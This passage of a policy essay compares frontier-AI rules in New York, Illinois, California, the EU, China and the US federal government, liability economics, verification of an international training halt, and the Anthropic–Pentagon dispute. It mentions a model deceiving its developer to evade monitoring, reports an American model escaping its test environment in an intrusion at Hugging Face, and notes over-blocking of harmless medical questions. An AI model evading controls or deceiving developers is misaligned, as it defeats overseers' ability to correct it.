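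Hochul had a fair point, since a company can't easily predict what a court will consider unreasonable. But the amendment also narrowed what developers have to report. The first text covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. July's intrusion at Hugging Face fits this description fairly well. Under the final text, as in California, developers must report an incident that causes no injury or catastrophe only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could plausibly argue that an intrusion like July's fell outside this definition.

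Illinois added an outside check that the other two states lack. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the state's bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a year later large developers must begin hiring an independent auditor annually. It also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the audit as a check on compliance with the act's framework requirements. An auditor could therefore catch a company that failed to monitor its training runs as promised, but might pass one that made only weak promises.

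China regulates the service more than the underlying model. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must stop and remove illegal content, correct the cause, for example by retraining the model, and act against users who break the law. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register. To pass that assessment under a 2024 technical standard, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. A national standard replaced it in November 2025. No American developer's framework sets numerical limits like these for both answering forbidden questions and refusing acceptable ones. But many of the forbidden questions concern politics, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

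The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

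| Rules | Specific safeguards | Required outcome | Disclosure or audit | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer chooses the mixture; more detail on security | Acceptable risk, by criteria the developer proposes | Reports to the Commission, which can run its own tests | Commission can restrict or withdraw it in the EU |
| California, SB 53 | None | None | Public framework, risk and incident reports | None |
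| New York, first RAISE text (repealed) | "Appropriate safeguards" | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Public safety protocol, incident reports | Court order |
| New York, final RAISE text | None | None | As in California, plus an ownership filing | None on safety grounds |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None | None | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | None in the official summary |
| China, generative AI rules | Content removal, correction, action against users | Pass marks in the technical standard | Security assessment and registration | Officials can suspend a service |
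| White House accord | Internal controls, board committee | None | Outside auditor | None |

The state laws may not last in their current form. In March 2026 the White House proposed overriding state AI laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the proposal as not enacted. Illinois has prepared for a federal replacement. Developers can satisfy parts of its law by complying with equivalent or stricter federal requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

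### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

All these rules apply before anyone is harmed. A state can also let victims sue afterwards, which gives a developer a reason to be careful without telling it how. The economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better if a company couldn't pay for all the harm it caused or if victims might never sue, because the threat of damages is too weak in those cases.

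Developers understand their models better than any regulator does, which favours holding them liable for harm over regulating them in advance. But no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and investigators might never trace one to a particular conversation with a chatbot. Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, but the saving is smaller here because a regulator would have to monitor perhaps a dozen frontier developers rather than millions of drivers.

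In another paper that year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that a combination can be better than either policy alone. Suppose two developers can each choose no safeguards, basic ones for $10 million or full ones for $45 million. The chance of an accident is then 2%, 1% or 0.5%. An accident would do $2 billion of harm at one company and $20 billion at the other, but the regulator can't tell which is which. Victims succeed in court 40% of the time. (All the numbers are invented.)

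| Policy | Lower-risk company | Higher-risk company | Safeguards plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring full safeguards | Full | Full | $200 million |
| Liability alone | None | Full | $185 million |
| Rule requiring basic safeguards, plus liability | Basic | Full | $175 million |

When companies can't be held liable for harm, a regulator overseeing a safer company and a more dangerous one should require full safeguards from both, which wastes money at the safer one. With liability in place, the regulator can settle for requiring basic safeguards, because fear of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous company do more.

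This depends on the dangerous company being able to pay damages. If it had only $5 billion, it would choose basic safeguards, and the total under the combined policy would rise to $240 million. The regulator would then do better, once again, to require full safeguards from both companies. A developer is in this position if its worst accident would cause damage worth many times what it owns. Strong liability law is therefore a poor reason to weaken the rules against catastrophes, though it is a better reason to weaken the rules against smaller harms, such as a deleted database.

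*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) examines whether liability and regulation are substitutes or complements. Under negligence law, the form of liability it studies, a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. Companies that can't predict how much care a court will require may take too little or too much. Where they would take too little, a minimum safety standard can correct this, and the regulator should set it lower than it would without liability.

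Kolstad and his co-authors used "complements" to mean that liability and regulation are worth using together. In the stricter sense used for the burglar alarm and the guard, the two look more like substitutes, because liability lets the regulator require less.

The model realistically assumes uncertainty about how much care a frontier developer owes, since courts have had few chances to decide this. It's less clear that developers respond by taking too little care. Fear of a lawsuit could also make a company block harmless medical questions, and a rule setting a minimum level of care wouldn't help with that.

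California and New York leave existing liability law in place, but New York's act doesn't let private citizens sue for violations of the act itself. The EU's separate law on defective products now expressly covers software and applies to products first sold after 9 December 2026.

### A pause ordered by a state

A government can make every AI company in its territory pause, so none of them has to worry that domestic competitors will continue without it. That worry about competitors led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause alone. But a government can't impose a pause abroad. The European Commission, for instance, can take an American model off the EU market, but it can't stop the developer from training or using it in the United States.

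For an international halt to hold, each government would need evidence that the others had stopped. If inspectors had a 10% chance each month of finding a secret training run, they would catch 72% of runs that last a year but only 27% of runs that last three months. Better algorithms therefore make secret runs harder to detect if they shorten training, and they may also reduce the number of chips a run needs.

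*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need for such a halt. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The paper concentrates on advanced chips because large data centres are much easier to find than new ideas. It lists 35 tools and grades how ready each is. The table gives examples.

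| Task | No technical obstacle | Needs considerable work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments, inspect data centres | Move chips into declared data centres | Chips that verify their own location |
| Control manufacture | Spot new factories, confirm that one has shut | Inspect working factories | Confirm that new chips contain control hardware |
| Control use | Limit training computation, restrict data centres | Define dangerous capabilities | Controls in chips or software, limits on home computers |
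| Check developers | Reporting, outside tests, whistleblowers, spying | Auditors inside companies | AI auditors |
| Stop models spreading | Restrict access and the publication of weights | Protect weights and research secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware |
| Limit research | Track important researchers | Ban and watch dangerous lines of research | None listed |

By this count, 15 of the 35 tools face no technical obstacle and eight have no prototype. The grades measure only technical feasibility. Following researchers around, for example, is technically easy, but many people would find it intolerable. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous models after release would be even more intrusive.

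The tools a government would need depend on when it acts. The simplest plan Barnett and colleagues describe is to stop making advanced chips. These are made in a few dozen expensive factories, which rival states could monitor by satellite and through their electricity use. Barnett and colleagues think this could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without restrictions on existing chips or research. That depends on the world not yet having enough chips to build dangerous AI, which looks much less likely now that OpenAI has rated a finished model as critical for cyberattacks.

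Another plan is for the case where governments don't act until AI has done serious damage. They would first deal with the emergency and then monitor computing worldwide, either switching chips off or allowing only work that inspectors could verify. Shutting down the dangerous system would be fairly simple if it ran only in data centres, but might be impossible if copies had spread to personal computers. The paper proposes studying last resorts for that situation, including cutting off parts of the electricity grid.

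Under both plans, a halt depends on monitoring. A company that lacks a good monitor can pause its own training run, because it knows whether it has stopped. States that don't trust one another need monitoring to confirm that the others have stopped, so for them monitoring and pausing are complements from the start. Access restrictions matter too, because a halt in training does nothing about a dangerous model whose weights are already public.

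### The race argument and its limits

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, gave the best-known argument against restriction after the government limited access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes him as saying that America was in a global race and that the way to win was to be "pro-innovation". He added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Sacks had also objected to the earlier, 90-day draft of the June executive order, according to a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

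The same Axios article gives some support for his position. In two evaluations, Chinese systems had matched the best American models on cybersecurity, and use of open Chinese models was growing quickly. If that was right, restricting an American model would hinder American defenders while many attackers used a Chinese one. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that American laboratories had progressed so quickly because they kept overtaking one another. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky expected investors to value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products.

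This is a reasonable argument against withholding a model whose abilities are already widely available. It is much weaker against rules that require developers to secure their weights, since a foreign rival that stole them could catch up at once. Incident reports and audits would hardly slow a large company either. A lead over China also doesn't protect Americans from an American model that escapes its test environment, as one did in the incident that affected Hugging Face.

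The main argument for state action is that companies don't suffer all the harm a disaster causes and can revoke their own promises. A law can impose the same requirements on every domestic competitor, which is partly why Amodei now asks for one. Sacks could reply that this only moves the problem abroad, which would be true of some restrictions. The case for a domestic law is therefore stronger when a safeguard prevents harm at home whatever foreign developers do than when its value depends on their cooperation.

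Some people Axios interviewed objected less to restriction than to how officials decided on it. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Published thresholds would help, but Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, warned that companies could game the benchmarks. Officials need some discretion to prevent this, which will make their decisions harder for companies to predict.

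### When the state wants fewer safeguards

In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused. He wrote that current models weren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could build a detailed picture of anyone's life from data the government may lawfully buy.

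The Pentagon said it did not intend to do either, that the law already limited its conduct, and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, a measure intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and courts in California and Washington reached different provisional decisions that spring.

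The Pentagon was right that voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, and a military that needed each supplier's approval for an operation would be hard to run. But allowing "any lawful purpose" protects people only as much as the law does, and Amodei argued that the law on surveillance hadn't kept up. A company's refusal also matters less if a competitor will take the contract on looser terms. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same two uses, but critics questioned whether the wording was as firm.

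The new AI laws mostly do not address this dispute. California and New York exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. When a government is the customer, the developer's contract may therefore contain limits that no AI law imposes.

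The same administration that punished Anthropic for insisting on its limits shut down Fable 5 less than four months later because the model's safeguards seemed too weak. The two decisions are hard to explain by a desire for safer AI alone, and make more sense if officials wanted the government, rather than the company, to decide who could use the most powerful models and for what.
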